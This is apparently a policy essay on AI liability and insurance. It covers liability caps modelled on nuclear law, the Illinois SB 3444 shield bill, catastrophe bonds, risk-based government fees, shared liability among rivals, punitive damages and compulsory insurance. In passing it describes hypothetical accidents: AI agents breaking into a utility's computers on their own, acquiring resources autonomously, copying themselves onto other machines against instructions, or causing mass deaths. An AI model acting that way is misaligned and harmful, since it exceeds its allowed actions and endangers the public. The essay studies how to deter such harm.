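| $8 billion | $6 billion | 50 | 80 |
| $8 billion | $8 billion | 40 | 80 |
| $5 billion | No insurance | 40 | 40 |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | 45 | 50 |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | 25 | 50 |

Trout is right that a cap above an uninsured developer's assets does not weaken its incentives. The developer saves $40 million by taking the precaution whether the cap is $5 billion, $8 billion or absent, because it can never lose more than its $4 billion in assets.

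If the cap is $8 billion and the developer has insurance with full pass-through, the saving doubles to $80 million, and the developer takes the precaution. If the pass-through is one-half, a $4 billion policy brings the saving to $60 million, and the developer breaks even. If the law makes it insure the whole $8 billion, the saving falls to $40 million, the same as without insurance. With a $5 billion cap, the saving can't exceed $50 million under any policy, so the developer never takes the precaution.

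The precaution is worthwhile only if the cap is above $6 billion with full pass-through, or above $8 billion with half. The cap has to be higher when insurers are worse at rewarding care. When insurers know little about AI safety, a cap "well above" the developer's assets may therefore need to be close to the full loss.

The improvement comes entirely from the insurance. For any policy, a cap either reduces the saving or leaves it unchanged. For example, a $6 billion policy with half pass-through saves the developer $70 million without a cap but $50 million with an $8 billion cap, because the developer then has $2 billion of its own money at stake.

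A developer's assets can also outgrow a cap. In 2025 a $100 billion cap would have been well above Anthropic's valuation of about $60 billion. It would now be below the $131 billion the company reported having on hand, so it would protect money that victims could otherwise claim. Even a $200 billion cap may be less than some big technology companies could pay.

The cap affects activity in a similar way. In the earlier example, releasing the model earns the developer $150 million a year and creates a 2 per cent yearly chance of the $10 billion accident. With an $8 billion cap and at least $4 billion of accurately priced insurance, the developer expects to pay $160 million a year in premiums and damages, so it cancels the release. With a $5 billion cap, it expects to pay at most $100 million a year, so it goes ahead even though the expected harm is $200 million a year.

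The best argument for a cap is that it might persuade insurers to sell more cover. A policy limit already protects an insurer on each policy, so it is not obvious why insurers would also need a legal cap. Arceneaux and colleagues, relying largely on what ANI told them, explain that without the cap every supplier to a nuclear plant would want its own policy. One accident could then lead to claims on many policies, and insurers would offer less on each. AI insurers have the same worry about covering a developer and hundreds of its customers. But exclusive liability would remove much of that danger even without a cap, since victims could claim from only one company. ANI's members also benefit from the cap, so they have an interest in defending it.

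### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

ANI's nuclear policy names a facility and covers radioactive material that is there, has escaped from it or is being transported to or from it. An AI agent, by contrast, may run on a customer's computers and use a model that one company built, another retrained and a third connected to its own machinery. If all liability falls on "the developer", a court must decide which of them that is before anyone is compensated.

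Parties would also dispute whether an accident counted as critical. A careful developer would argue that it did not, because it might owe nothing under negligence law, while a careless developer facing damages far above the cap would argue that it did. Even the definition of a nuclear incident has been disputed. In 2015 an American appeals court allowed landowners to bring state-law claims over contamination too slight to qualify, and ANI fears that other landowners will now avoid the Act in the same way.

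A threshold that applies to each unit separately can also exempt a large project made of small units. Operators of reactors below 100 megawatts don't have to contribute to the shared payments. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a design planned by the company NuScale, with six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool of water. The plant would produce 462 megawatts, but its operator would need at most $74 million of liability insurance. An AI law that applied only above a certain amount of training computation might similarly not cover a dangerous system built from several smaller models.

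The shared payments also depend on having many owners that the government can make pay. An owner that refuses can lose its operating license. A foreign developer that lets anyone download its model has no such license, and a start-up could hardly guarantee $158 million for another company's accident.

Misuse is perhaps the hardest problem. Price-Anderson covers accidents caused by theft or sabotage, which sets a precedent for making a company pay for what criminals do with its technology. Similar liability would give AI developers a strong reason to guard against misuse, but it could weaken their customers' reasons to do so. Suppose a power company could cut the chance of a $10 billion AI accident from 2 to 1 per cent by spending $1 million a year on manual checks. If only the developer is liable, the checks would not save the power company anything in damages. Trout responds that customers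 can do less to prevent accidents as models become more autonomous. Developers could also require such checks in their contracts, but they would then have to make sure customers carried them out.

Insurers may not want to cover misuse either. ANI covers terrorism at full limits because the federal government reinsures that risk. Without that reinsurance, ANI would probably make all its customers share one limit for terrorist attacks, as it did for a time after September 11, 2001.

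### Bills that would limit AI developers' liability

American lawmakers have more often proposed shielding AI developers from lawsuits than capping their liability the way the law does for nuclear operators. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, if the developers publish certain technical documents.

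The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill also known as SB 3444, would exempt developers of certain AI models from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. It covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train or exceed a set amount of computation. To qualify for the exemption, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests.

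The bill defines a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. If an agent broke into a utility's computers on its own because its developer was negligent, the developer could owe the full amount for $900 million of damage but would owe nothing for $1.1 billion.

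In the model, the Illinois bill amounts to a liability cap of zero for the largest accidents. The precaution that saved an uninsured developer $40 million a year would save it nothing in damages, and insurance could not help, because an insurer does not pay damages that its customer does not owe. The developer would still have a reason to follow its published protocol. But the bill only lists the topics the protocol must cover and does not set a level of safety for the model, so a developer could qualify for the liability shield with weak standards. The lawyer Elena Gurevich, quoted in PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, objects that the bill reduces liability to "compliance rituals".

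OpenAI supported the bill (Tolomia, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, 2026), but Anthropic took a different position, according to PPC Land. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which opposes the shield, said that 90 per cent of people the group polled in Illinois were against exempting AI companies from liability (quoted in Capitol Fax, *It's just a bill*, 2026). A poll question about "exempting" companies that doesn't mention the conditions probably overstates the opposition. The bill missed its deadline, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

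Some legal limits do not affect what victims can recover. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, limits fines to $1 million for each violation. A developer that broke the law and caused $10 billion of harm could still owe its victims the full $10 billion. Another Illinois bill, SB 315, would require safety reports and audits, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that only the state could enforce it. Victims could not sue for a breach of SB 315 itself, but this restriction would not bar them from suing for negligence.

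Congress has concentrated on whether federal law should override state law. A House draft from June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override them, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Overriding state laws could have a similar effect to a liability cap if it removed the laws under which victims sue. The Senate draft's blocking power would bring AI closer to the licensing system that the Supreme Court relied on in *Duke Power*.

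Other proposals would expose developers to more liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and are preparing bills on company liability. A federal liability shield like the one in Illinois therefore looks unlikely in the next Congress, unless its supporters offer something substantial in return, such as compulsory insurance.

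## Who pays for losses above the limit

When a loss exceeds both the policy limit and the developer's assets, the victims bear the rest unless someone else pays it. In the warehouse accident, each of the fifty companies did not receive $320,000 of its award. A company that had insured its own stock could claim on that policy, and its insurer could then try to recover the money from the bankrupt developer. The insurer's other customers would eventually bear some of the cost through higher premiums.

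*Addressing Growing Protection Gaps through Better Public-Private Insurance Programmes* (Schernberg, 2026) reports that natural disasters caused about $6.9 trillion of property losses between 1980 and 2024, 67 per cent of them uninsured. Governments often cover some of the uninsured losses, but their help is typically slow, insufficient and unpredictable. Who pays for AI accidents may soon become a political question. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) predicts conflict over it because the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

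### When developers expect a rescue

Governments find it hard to refuse help after a disaster, even when no law requires them to give it. A developer that expects a rescue has less to lose from an accident and so less reason to prevent one. Trout calls this "charity hazard". The expectation alone can make a company careless, even if the rescue never comes.

The developer in the earlier model has $4 billion in assets and might cause a $10 billion accident. Without insurance, the $60 million precaution saves it $40 million a year. If its owners think there is a 50% chance that the government would pay the victims and let the company keep its assets, the precaution saves only $20 million. If they expect the government to help victims only after the company has lost everything, the precaution still saves $40 million, so a promise to help victims weakens the incentive to take precautions less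 than a promise to save the company.

Help for victims can still reduce a developer's incentive to prevent accidents it could pay for. Suppose an accident would cause $2 billion in losses, including $500 million of emergency work that the government never bills to the developer. A precaution that lowers the annual chance of this accident by 1 percentage point then saves the developer an average of $15 million a year instead of $20 million.

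Trout thinks developers can expect a rescue only if a disaster is large enough to force an emergency response and the government considers the AI industry too important to lose. The first condition holds until researchers can rule out the worst risks, and Trout thinks the second is increasingly likely to hold. The help might come as cheap loans or government contracts, which voters may not recognize as a bailout.

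There is little evidence on how often governments rescue a company that clearly caused a disaster. Trout briefly examined the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found that such help was quite limited, although the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services and funds. An AI disaster might also provoke strict regulation, which would make a rescue less likely.

Trout and colleagues expect that covering AI catastrophes will take purpose-built arrangements. The table compares four proposals for settling in advance who pays.

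| Proposal | Who pays | When | Does the price depend on the developer's safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, in return for yearly payments from the developer | Investors put up the money before any accident | Yes, if someone can build a reliable safety index |
| Government insurer | Developers through fees, and taxpayers if the fees fall short | Fees before each training run | Yes, as far as experts can judge it |
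| Shared residual liability | The other leading developers | After the accident | Mostly on the developer's size |
| Punitive damages | A developer that has caused a smaller accident | After the smaller accident | Yes, through a jury's estimate of the risk |

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass hurricane and earthquake losses to investors. In the AI Frontiers commentary *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil propose that AI developers do the same. Investors would put, say, $100 million into a separate company, which would keep it in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly sum, much like a premium. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the separate company would release some or all of the $100 million to pay for the damage, and the investors would lose that amount. Otherwise, they would get their money back when the bond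 ended.

Reti and Weil estimate that bond investors would lose an average of 2 per cent of their money a year. Because that figure is so uncertain, investors would also want an extra return of four to six times that loss. The developer would then pay 10 to 14 per cent a year, or $10 million to $14 million on a $100 million bond. That is more than the 6 to 10 per cent that insurers have suggested for catastrophic AI cover, but a bond has the advantage that the money is already set aside.

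The bonds would be small at first. If five leading developers each paid about $10 million a year, together they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most 5 per cent of a $10 billion loss. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

Under the proposal, each developer's payment would depend on an independent index of its safety. Suppose the $60 million precaution halves the chance that a $100 million bond pays out, from 2 to 1 per cent a year. If the index reflected this and investors still charged the same multiple of their expected loss, the developer's annual payment would halve to between $5 million and $7 million. It would save that much each year, even though the investors' expected loss fell by only $1 million. Per dollar of cover, this rewards care more than an accurate insurance premium does. But the saving on a $100 million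 bond is too small to pay for the precaution, and nobody has yet built the index.

The bond also needs a trigger, the event that releases the money. A court award is an accurate trigger, but victims might wait years for it. A measurable event is a faster trigger. One of Reti and Weil's examples is an AI that gains access to more than a set amount of resources on its own.

Such a trigger could miss a real disaster. If a faulty update from an AI agent blacked out a region, the damage might reach $10 billion without the agent acquiring any resources, and the bond would pay nothing. The bond could also pay when nobody was hurt, for example if an agent took over thousands of computers and engineers shut it down within an hour. Reti and Weil suggest setting the money aside when the measurable event occurs and paying it out only after a court confirms liability. That would prevent payments when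 there was no harm, but it would not help victims of the blackout.

The remaining option is to pay when AI losses across the industry exceed a set total. Nobody would then have to prove which developer caused which loss, but each developer would gain less from its own precautions.

Investors might also worry that an AI catastrophe would cause them losses elsewhere. Hurricanes have little effect on the stock market, but an AI catastrophe would probably push down the price of AI shares. Reti and Weil say investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks. They add that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, it would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers had assumed. It could equally be a sign that investors did not trust the trigger.

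### What terrorism insurance shows about public support

Catastrophe bonds would leave most of a very large loss unpaid, so proposals for covering the rest usually involve the government. Terrorism insurance is a useful precedent. Insurers stopped offering it in Britain after an IRA bomb damaged London's Baltic Exchange in 1992, and in the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Both governments brought insurers back by promising to share the largest losses.

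The British government charges for its guarantee of terrorism insurance. Insurers pass terrorism risks to a mutual, Pool Re, which pays the Treasury half of its premiums and a quarter of its profits. Schernberg reports that Pool Re has paid the Treasury more than £2 billion, built up £7 billion of its own funds, and never used the guarantee.

The American terrorism insurance program charges nothing in advance. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) explain that insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover and pay the first part of any losses. The government pays most of the losses above a threshold, then recovers some or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies.

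These arrangements give insurers different incentives. If Pool Re's premiums reflect risk, a British insurer that covers more dangerous buildings pays more for public support before any loss occurs. In the United States, policyholders in general pay the surcharge, so if one insurer's customers pay 2 per cent of the premiums that carry it, they repay only about 2 per cent of what the government spent on that insurer's claims.

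Trout cites evidence that the American program has created more moral hazard among insurers than similar programs in other developed countries, and the AIUC report on AI agents warns that the American program works as a subsidy. The American and British programs both restored private cover. But Pool Re's record does not show that Britain charges the right price, because a guarantee against very rare losses can go unused for decades even if its price is far too low.

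CSIS wants Congress to prepare a government backstop for AI that would pay only after the industry had paid a great deal. It cites a design in which private insurance covers roughly the first $500 million, an industry-funded pool covers losses into the low tens of billions, and the government covers losses beyond that. The law would have to define an AI catastrophe precisely to avoid disputes over coverage. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought until January 2024 over whether the policies' exclusion for acts of war applied to $1.4 billion in losses.

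A free guarantee can make developers less careful from the day Congress passes it, an effect called charity hazard. CSIS overlooks this when it says that a backstop that never paid out would cost nothing. The large industry layer would reduce charity hazard, because developers would have to pay tens of billions of dollars before taxpayers paid anything.

To price a guarantee, a government needs some idea of how large the losses could be. Every year the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centers in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI. It would be cheap, since the Treasury's whole terrorism insurance program costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run. But it wouldn't estimate how likely the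 losses are, which the government also needs to know to set a price.

### A government insurer with risk-based fees

In 2024 Trout proposed that a government insurer cover disasters that private insurers cannot. Every developer that trained a model above a certain amount of computation would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. A public agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and surveyed experts would estimate their probability.

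Suppose the agency thinks a disaster would cost $100 billion, and the experts put the chance that a planned model causes it at 1 in 1,000. The fee would be $100 million. If the developer adopted safeguards that persuaded the experts to halve their estimate, it would save $50 million.

The fee has to follow the developer's safety closely, because a fully insured developer has little else at stake. In the earlier model, a fully insured developer would find the $60 million precaution worthwhile only if the pass-through was above 0.6. Governments have mostly charged fees that follow safety much less closely. The United States once charged nuclear plants for public cover according to their power output, which gave operators no reason to run them more safely. One of Trout's sample survey questions is about the danger of "an AI trained on compute x". If experts answered only that question, a careful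 developer and a careless one would pay the same for models trained on the same compute, so the survey would also need questions about individual developers.

Experts may not answer honestly, and the agency cannot check their answers against disasters that have not happened. Trout would therefore pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

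Suppose the agency asks 100 experts whether the chance of disaster is above 1 in 1,000, and also asks them to predict how many will say yes. They all predict 30, but 45 say yes. Each answer earns a score equal to the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

- A yes scores ln(45/30), or about 0.41.
- A no scores ln(55/70), or about −0.24.

If each point is worth $10,000, an expert who said yes gains about $4,100 and one who said no loses about $2,400. The agency could deduct the loss from a flat fee. The full method also rewards accurate predictions, so that experts take the prediction question seriously.

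The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who privately considers the model dangerous will expect more yes answers than the group as a whole predicts, and will therefore expect a yes to score well. An expert who considers it safe will likewise expect a no to score well. Each expert does best on average by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do too.

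Developers would take part in the survey because they know the most about their models, but they would have a strong reason to lie. A $4,100 reward would not persuade a developer to answer honestly if a false answer could cut its fee by $10 million. Trout suggests paying much larger rewards, or ignoring a developer's answer when calculating its own fee. Under the second option, a developer could still exaggerate the danger of its rivals' models, so Trout wants the great majority of respondents to be independent. Trout would also fine developers for colluding and bar participants from surveying the experts beforehand.

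Even a perfect version of this survey would reward experts for honesty rather than accuracy. If nearly all of them relied on the same mistaken theory, they could score well and the fee would still be wrong. Trout says the studies so far support the method but that it needs more testing.

Accurate fees might also be politically difficult. The US government's flood insurance program for homeowners has built up large debts, and Schernberg notes that attempts to return its prices to levels that reflect risk have triggered a political backlash. AI developers facing fees of $100 million would probably resist too.

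Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, adding more public money to projects that several developers support. This would give developers more reason to help fund research that benefits them all. Trout favors a formula called quadratic financing, in which a project's total budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project that received $4 million from one developer would get nothing from the government, while one that received $1 million from each of four developers would get another $12 million, for a total of $16 million.

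### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a leading AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other leading developers, rather than taxpayers, would have to pay the rest. American states use a similar system for insurance companies, in which the surviving insurers pay the claims of one that fails.

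Suppose the developer with $4 billion causes the $10 billion accident, leaving four rivals to pay the other $6 billion. Friedman would divide this according to how risky each rival is. If a formula gave them shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, they would pay $2.4 billion, $1.8 billion, $1.2 billion and $600 million.

The rivals would then have a reason to watch each other. The uninsured developer does not take the $60 million precaution, because it would save only $40 million a year. But the precaution would also save the four rivals a combined $60 million a year by lowering the chance of the accident by 1 percentage point. They could pay the developer $25 million a year to take it, and all five would gain. Friedman expects developers to make safety agreements of this kind, share tools for controlling AI and perhaps insure each other. The law might need to exempt such cooperation from antitrust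 rules.

Developers would find these bargains hard to make because they would have to let competitors inspect their work, and each would prefer the others to pay. Trout doubts that the prospect of a bill after a disaster is enough to make companies organize. American nuclear operators have shared liability for large accidents since 1975, but they set up their joint safety body only after Three Mile Island.

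The arrangement is also unfair to careful developers. A company that had never had an accident could owe $600 million for a competitor's recklessness. Friedman says safer companies would owe less, but the proposed formula estimates risk from computing power, the number of model parameters and revenue from AI. A large, careful developer could therefore owe far more than a small, reckless one, as with premiums based on revenue. A formula that included audit results would be fairer, but someone would have to judge how much safer each audited company was.

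Sharing these losses could create moral hazard if it protected the company that caused the accident. Friedman's simplest answer is to make that company spend all its assets before the others pay, which resembles the insurance Weil prefers. But Friedman worries that this could destroy a company close to an important safety discovery, or let a less scrupulous competitor buy what was left. An alternative is to rescue the company with a loan.

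The industry might not have the money to cover the losses either. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, and an AI disaster of that size could also reduce the value of every AI company. The responsible developer's rivals would then have to pay when investors were least willing to lend to them.

### Punitive damages after a smaller accident

Weil proposes punitive damages that would charge a developer for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. In the interview with AXRP, Weil gives the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, the loss would be $10 trillion, so releasing the system causes $1 billion of expected harm, but no court could collect $10 trillion after the catastrophe. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the same weakness first causes a smaller accident, punitive damages of $2 billion for that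 accident would make the developer expect to pay the full $1 billion. If the chance of a smaller accident is only 1 per cent, the damages would have to be $100 billion, which few developers could pay. The proposal therefore works best for dangers that usually cause a smaller accident first.

Weil would set higher damages where preventing a smaller accident would also help prevent a catastrophe. Libel by a chatbot would not qualify, because a developer can fix that problem without making its models less able to help build a weapon. An agent copying itself onto other computers against instructions might qualify, because the measures that would have stopped it might also prevent a much worse accident.

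Trout objects that suitable warning accidents may be hard to find, that courts' estimates of the larger risk would vary widely, and that developers might respond by hiring better lawyers. American law would also have to change, because courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how large they can be relative to ordinary damages. Weil replies that juries don't have to be precise as long as their mistakes don't lean in one direction.

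That reply fails if developers cannot pay the largest awards. Suppose the right award is $4 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $1 billion or $7 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $4 billion in assets would pay either $1 billion or $4 billion, an average of only $2.5 billion.

Insurance could fill that gap if the law allowed it. American states disagree about whether insurers may pay punitive damages, and some forbid it because a wrongdoer hardly feels a punishment that an insurer pays for. That reason is weaker here, since these damages would be meant to charge developers for a risk, not to express outrage at their conduct. If insurers could tell which developers were running such risks, they could charge them higher premiums now, before any harm occurred. Otherwise, the insurance would protect reckless developers from the damages meant to restrain them.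 A state could reasonably allow this insurance only above a large retention, which the developer would pay itself.

Weil would also link punitive damages to the insurance a developer can buy. Courts would start by treating harm above a fairly low threshold as uninsurable. Weil thinks current policies reach about $10 billion at most. If a developer showed that it could buy a $100 billion policy, only the risk of harm above $100 billion would count towards punitive damages. Developers would then have a reason to seek higher limits, even for losses that would otherwise bankrupt them.

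Punitive damages would not compensate the victims of a later catastrophe, because the money would go to people hurt in an earlier, smaller accident. A government that wanted to compensate the catastrophe's victims would still need a fund, a guarantee or some other source of money.

### Harm that leaves nobody to sue or pay

Some harms are too large for any of these arrangements to compensate. If an AI killed most of humanity, or did so much damage that courts stopped working, no one would sue or collect a judgment. The investors in a catastrophe bond might be dead, and Trout acknowledges that governments could not pay for an existential disaster either.

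Charges that developers pay before a disaster, such as government fees, bond payments and punitive damages after a warning accident, could still make them more careful. Billing a developer's rivals after the disaster would not have this effect if the disaster would leave no rivals to pay.

Any charge for the risk of extinction would depend on numbers that nobody can check. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would justify a charge of $80 billion, and a chance of one in 100 million would justify $800 million. Experts have no past accidents to show them which probability is closer to the truth, yet a large developer could afford to release the model at the lower charge and not at the higher one.

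Weil would want a developer that saw a one-in-a-million chance of extinction to delay release until it could examine the model better. A developer in a close race might refuse to wait, whatever it had to pay. Weil accepts that governments may also need to require specific safety measures, as long as they do not remove victims' right to sue.

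## Choosing the limit, the buyers and the insurer in a compulsory scheme

Developers are unlikely to buy high policy limits unless a law makes them. If the $40 million accident has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the maker of the warehouse agent would lose an average of $200,000 a year without insurance, because it has only $20 million to lose. Insurance for the full $40 million would cost at least $400,000 a year, and the extra $200,000 would protect only the people the developer might harm.

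A developer rich enough to pay for its own accidents has a different reason to refuse insurance, because the premium would put it at a disadvantage to uninsured rivals. Insurers have suggested charging 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for catastrophic cover, so a $2 billion limit would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. A law that requires them all to insure removes that disadvantage. Trout adds that a mandate gives insurers more reason to make their customers safer, because in a voluntary market a customer that becomes safe enough may stop buying insurance.

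### Two ways to require insurance

Trout compares a broad mandate, which would probably achieve little, with a narrow one that might make AI safer. Trout works for AIUC, an AI insurance company that could profit from compulsory insurance. However, Trout finished the research before joining, and the narrow mandate would probably give all the business to one specialized insurer.

| Choice | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
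|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many AI developers, and businesses that deploy AI | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophic risks |
| Minimum limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | No exclusions for infrastructure failure, for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, or for systemic failures of AI agents |
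| Captives owned by one company | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Insurer's financial strength | No minimum | For example, an A rating from the agency AM Best |

Trout expects no shortage of cover under the broad mandate, because several large insurers that specialize in unusual risks would compete to sell it. Uncertainty would push prices up, while competition for customers and claims data would push them down. Most insurers would wait for claims, as they usually do in a new market. They would also exclude AI from more of their ordinary policies and sell AI cover separately, so businesses would at least know what cover they had.

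Without a financial standard for insurers, some cover might be worth little. Suppose an insurer with $200 million of capital sells $100 million policies to 50 developers that all build on one model. If a defect in that model led to 50 full claims, the insurer would owe $5 billion and could pay only 4 per cent of it. Its owners can lose no more than their $200 million, so they have less reason to charge enough for the risk of a shared defect, much as a judgment-proof developer has less reason to take care. Trout thinks this problem would be modest, because insurers with low ratings might avoid such a new market.

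The largest developers would satisfy the broad mandate through captives. A premium paid to a captive stays within the corporate group, so the group has as much of its own money at stake as before. This avoids moral hazard, but no outsider questions the company's view of its own risks. Smaller developers would have to buy cover from an outside insurer. At typical tech E&O rates, a $100 million limit would cost $300,000 to $3 million a year, or 1.5 to 15 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 million.

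Insurers would almost certainly exclude catastrophes from these policies if the law allowed it. If it did not, they would risk at most $100 million on each policy. One industry insider told Trout that insurers might then form a working group on the subject, or just add it to the duties of someone who is already too busy.

The narrow mandate would have the opposite problem. Trout doubts that insurers would sell limits much above $500 million, and if they didn't, a law that required $2 billion would in effect bar the affected developers from operating.

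Allowing captives would solve this problem only for the largest companies. Google could put $2 billion into a captive and keep operating, while a smaller competitor would find no insurer. Trout would therefore bar captives, so that every developer covered by the law needs an outside insurer and has a reason to help create one.

### Is $2 billion the right limit?

Trout offers $2 billion as an example and does not derive it. In the earlier model, when the pass-through is one-half, a developer has the strongest incentive to take care if its limit equals the loss minus its own assets. A single limit therefore cannot suit both a start-up and Anthropic. For a $10 billion accident, a start-up with $500 million in assets would need a limit of $9.5 billion, while Anthropic, which could pay the whole loss in cash, would need no insurance.

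The narrow mandate mainly covers companies like Anthropic. Without insurance, a precaution that lowers the chance of the $10 billion accident by 1 percentage point saves Anthropic $100 million a year. With a $2 billion policy and a pass-through of one-half, it saves $90 million. The case for insuring such a company therefore depends on the insurer doing more than adjusting the premium, such as requiring a safeguard that overconfident managers would have skipped. One good requirement could outweigh the $10 million reduction in the company's incentive. A large retention would also preserve its full incentive to prevent smaller accidents.

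The law would also have to define what the limit includes. If legal fees counted towards a $2 billion limit, $100 million in fees would leave $1.9 billion for victims. If insurers could use sub-limits, they could comply with a ban on exclusions by covering power failures for only $10 million. If developers could buy claims-made policies, a developer that closed in 2028 might have no cover for a lawsuit in 2029, unless the law made it pay for an extension before closing.

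### A mutual or a compulsory pool

Trout proposes that the government should encourage the leading developers to form a mutual, and should threaten to create a joint underwriting association if they do not. In such an association, ordinary insurers share a risk that none of them wants to cover alone, and regulators can force them to take part. The American nuclear industry uses both kinds of insurer.

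Trout prefers a mutual because it would return surplus premiums to its members and could borrow their engineers to assess risks. Members would also put pressure on each other. According to Trout, nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting as regulators involve mutuals, although companies that agree to form one may already be more willing than most to cooperate on safety.

Suppose five developers each have a $2 billion limit and pay the mutual $150 million a year. The mutual would collect $750 million a year and need nearly three years to save enough for one full claim. If it could charge members up to ten times their yearly premium after heavy losses, as the nuclear operators' mutual can, it could collect up to $6 billion from the four members not responsible for the accident. Each of the four would pay $500 million towards a $2 billion claim, so a precaution that cut the yearly chance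 of the accident by 1 percentage point would save each of them an average of $5 million a year. They would therefore have good reason to support strict inspections.

But all this money would come from AI companies, whose value might collapse after an AI disaster. Outside insurers could help, although Trout and colleagues do not expect them to supply most of the money.

The members' control of the mutual is another difficulty. Trout argues that a mutual can be strict with its members because no single company controls the board. But in a mutual with five members, three could outvote the other two and set weak conditions that suited all three. Members might also use the mutual to keep out new competitors. The McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law but not from its ban on boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily turn a start-up away. It could still quote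 a premium the start-up could not afford. In the 2024 proposal, Trout suggested regulating premiums to prevent monopoly abuse.

A compulsory pool would avoid some of these problems, because its capital would come from outside the AI industry and developers would have no vote. Trout expects the pool to charge more than a mutual, have worse relations with developers and spend less on preventing accidents, but to do better than ordinary competing insurers. Forcing insurers to carry a risk they cannot price could put their other customers' cover at risk, so each insurer's share would have to be small compared with its capital.

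### Insurers or licensed verifiers

Some lawmakers would rather have experts certify developers than make developers buy insurance. Under this approach, the state sets safety goals and licenses private "independent verification organizations" to check whether developers meet them. Developers typically choose and pay their verifier. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that insurers would judge safety better because they would lose their own money if they were wrong.

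Supporters of verifiers say that legislators and government agencies understand AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They argue that specialist firms competing for work could keep up with the technology, and that a firm that approved dangerous systems could lose its reputation and its license. They often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose tests people trust even though manufacturers now pay for them.

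Weil replies that developers would look for the most lenient verifier, as securities issuers looked for generous credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A government could revoke the licenses of lax verifiers, but to identify them it would need the expertise it had hoped to find in the private sector. Weil adds that Underwriters Laboratories earned its authority while it answered to fire insurers. Manufacturers can pay for its tests today because the people a faulty product would hurt are usually their customers, who therefore demand safety, whereas much of the harm from AI would fall on people who aren't the developer's customers.

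The policy limit affects how much better an insurer's judgment would be than a verifier's. Suppose a developer says it has a 1 per cent yearly chance of an accident that would use up its limit, and the true chance is 2 per cent. An insurer that accepted the developer's figure when pricing a $500 million policy would lose an extra $5 million a year on average, so it would have good reason to pay for a careful investigation. On a $5 million policy, the same mistake would cost it only $50,000 a year, and it might be no more careful than a verifier that wanted to keep a client.

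Developers would usually choose their insurer too. In cyber insurance, customers and brokers took business away from insurers that wanted thorough inspections. A lenient insurer eventually pays for its mistakes, but if the accident is rare, its managers may have retired before it happens. Weil accepts that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor when a catastrophe is too large for it to cover. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and have the government monitor the risks that premiums don't reflect.

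Weil also answers the worry that an annual policy cannot keep up with AI. The policy would cover the developer as a whole, and major changes would trigger a new assessment during the year. Examples include a large new training run, a decision to let anyone download a model, and the discovery of abilities that earlier tests had missed.

Weil argues that the government would not need to judge which models are safe, because it would only set the minimum limit and check that insurers were financially sound. But setting a sensible minimum is harder than this suggests, because it requires estimating how large and how likely accidents are.

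A government could combine the two approaches by having insurers hire licensed verifiers. The verifiers would then answer to a client that loses money when they are wrong. They would still be useful for risks of losses above any policy limit, and for harm that courts would not make a developer pay for.

### Insurance without liability

Compulsory insurance does little if victims cannot win in court. *Liability and Insurance Comments* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) made this point to a California working group whose draft report had suggested encouraging insurance. A company that does not expect to pay for the harm it causes has no reason to insure against it. If the law requires it to insure anyway, the premium will not reflect the danger it poses.

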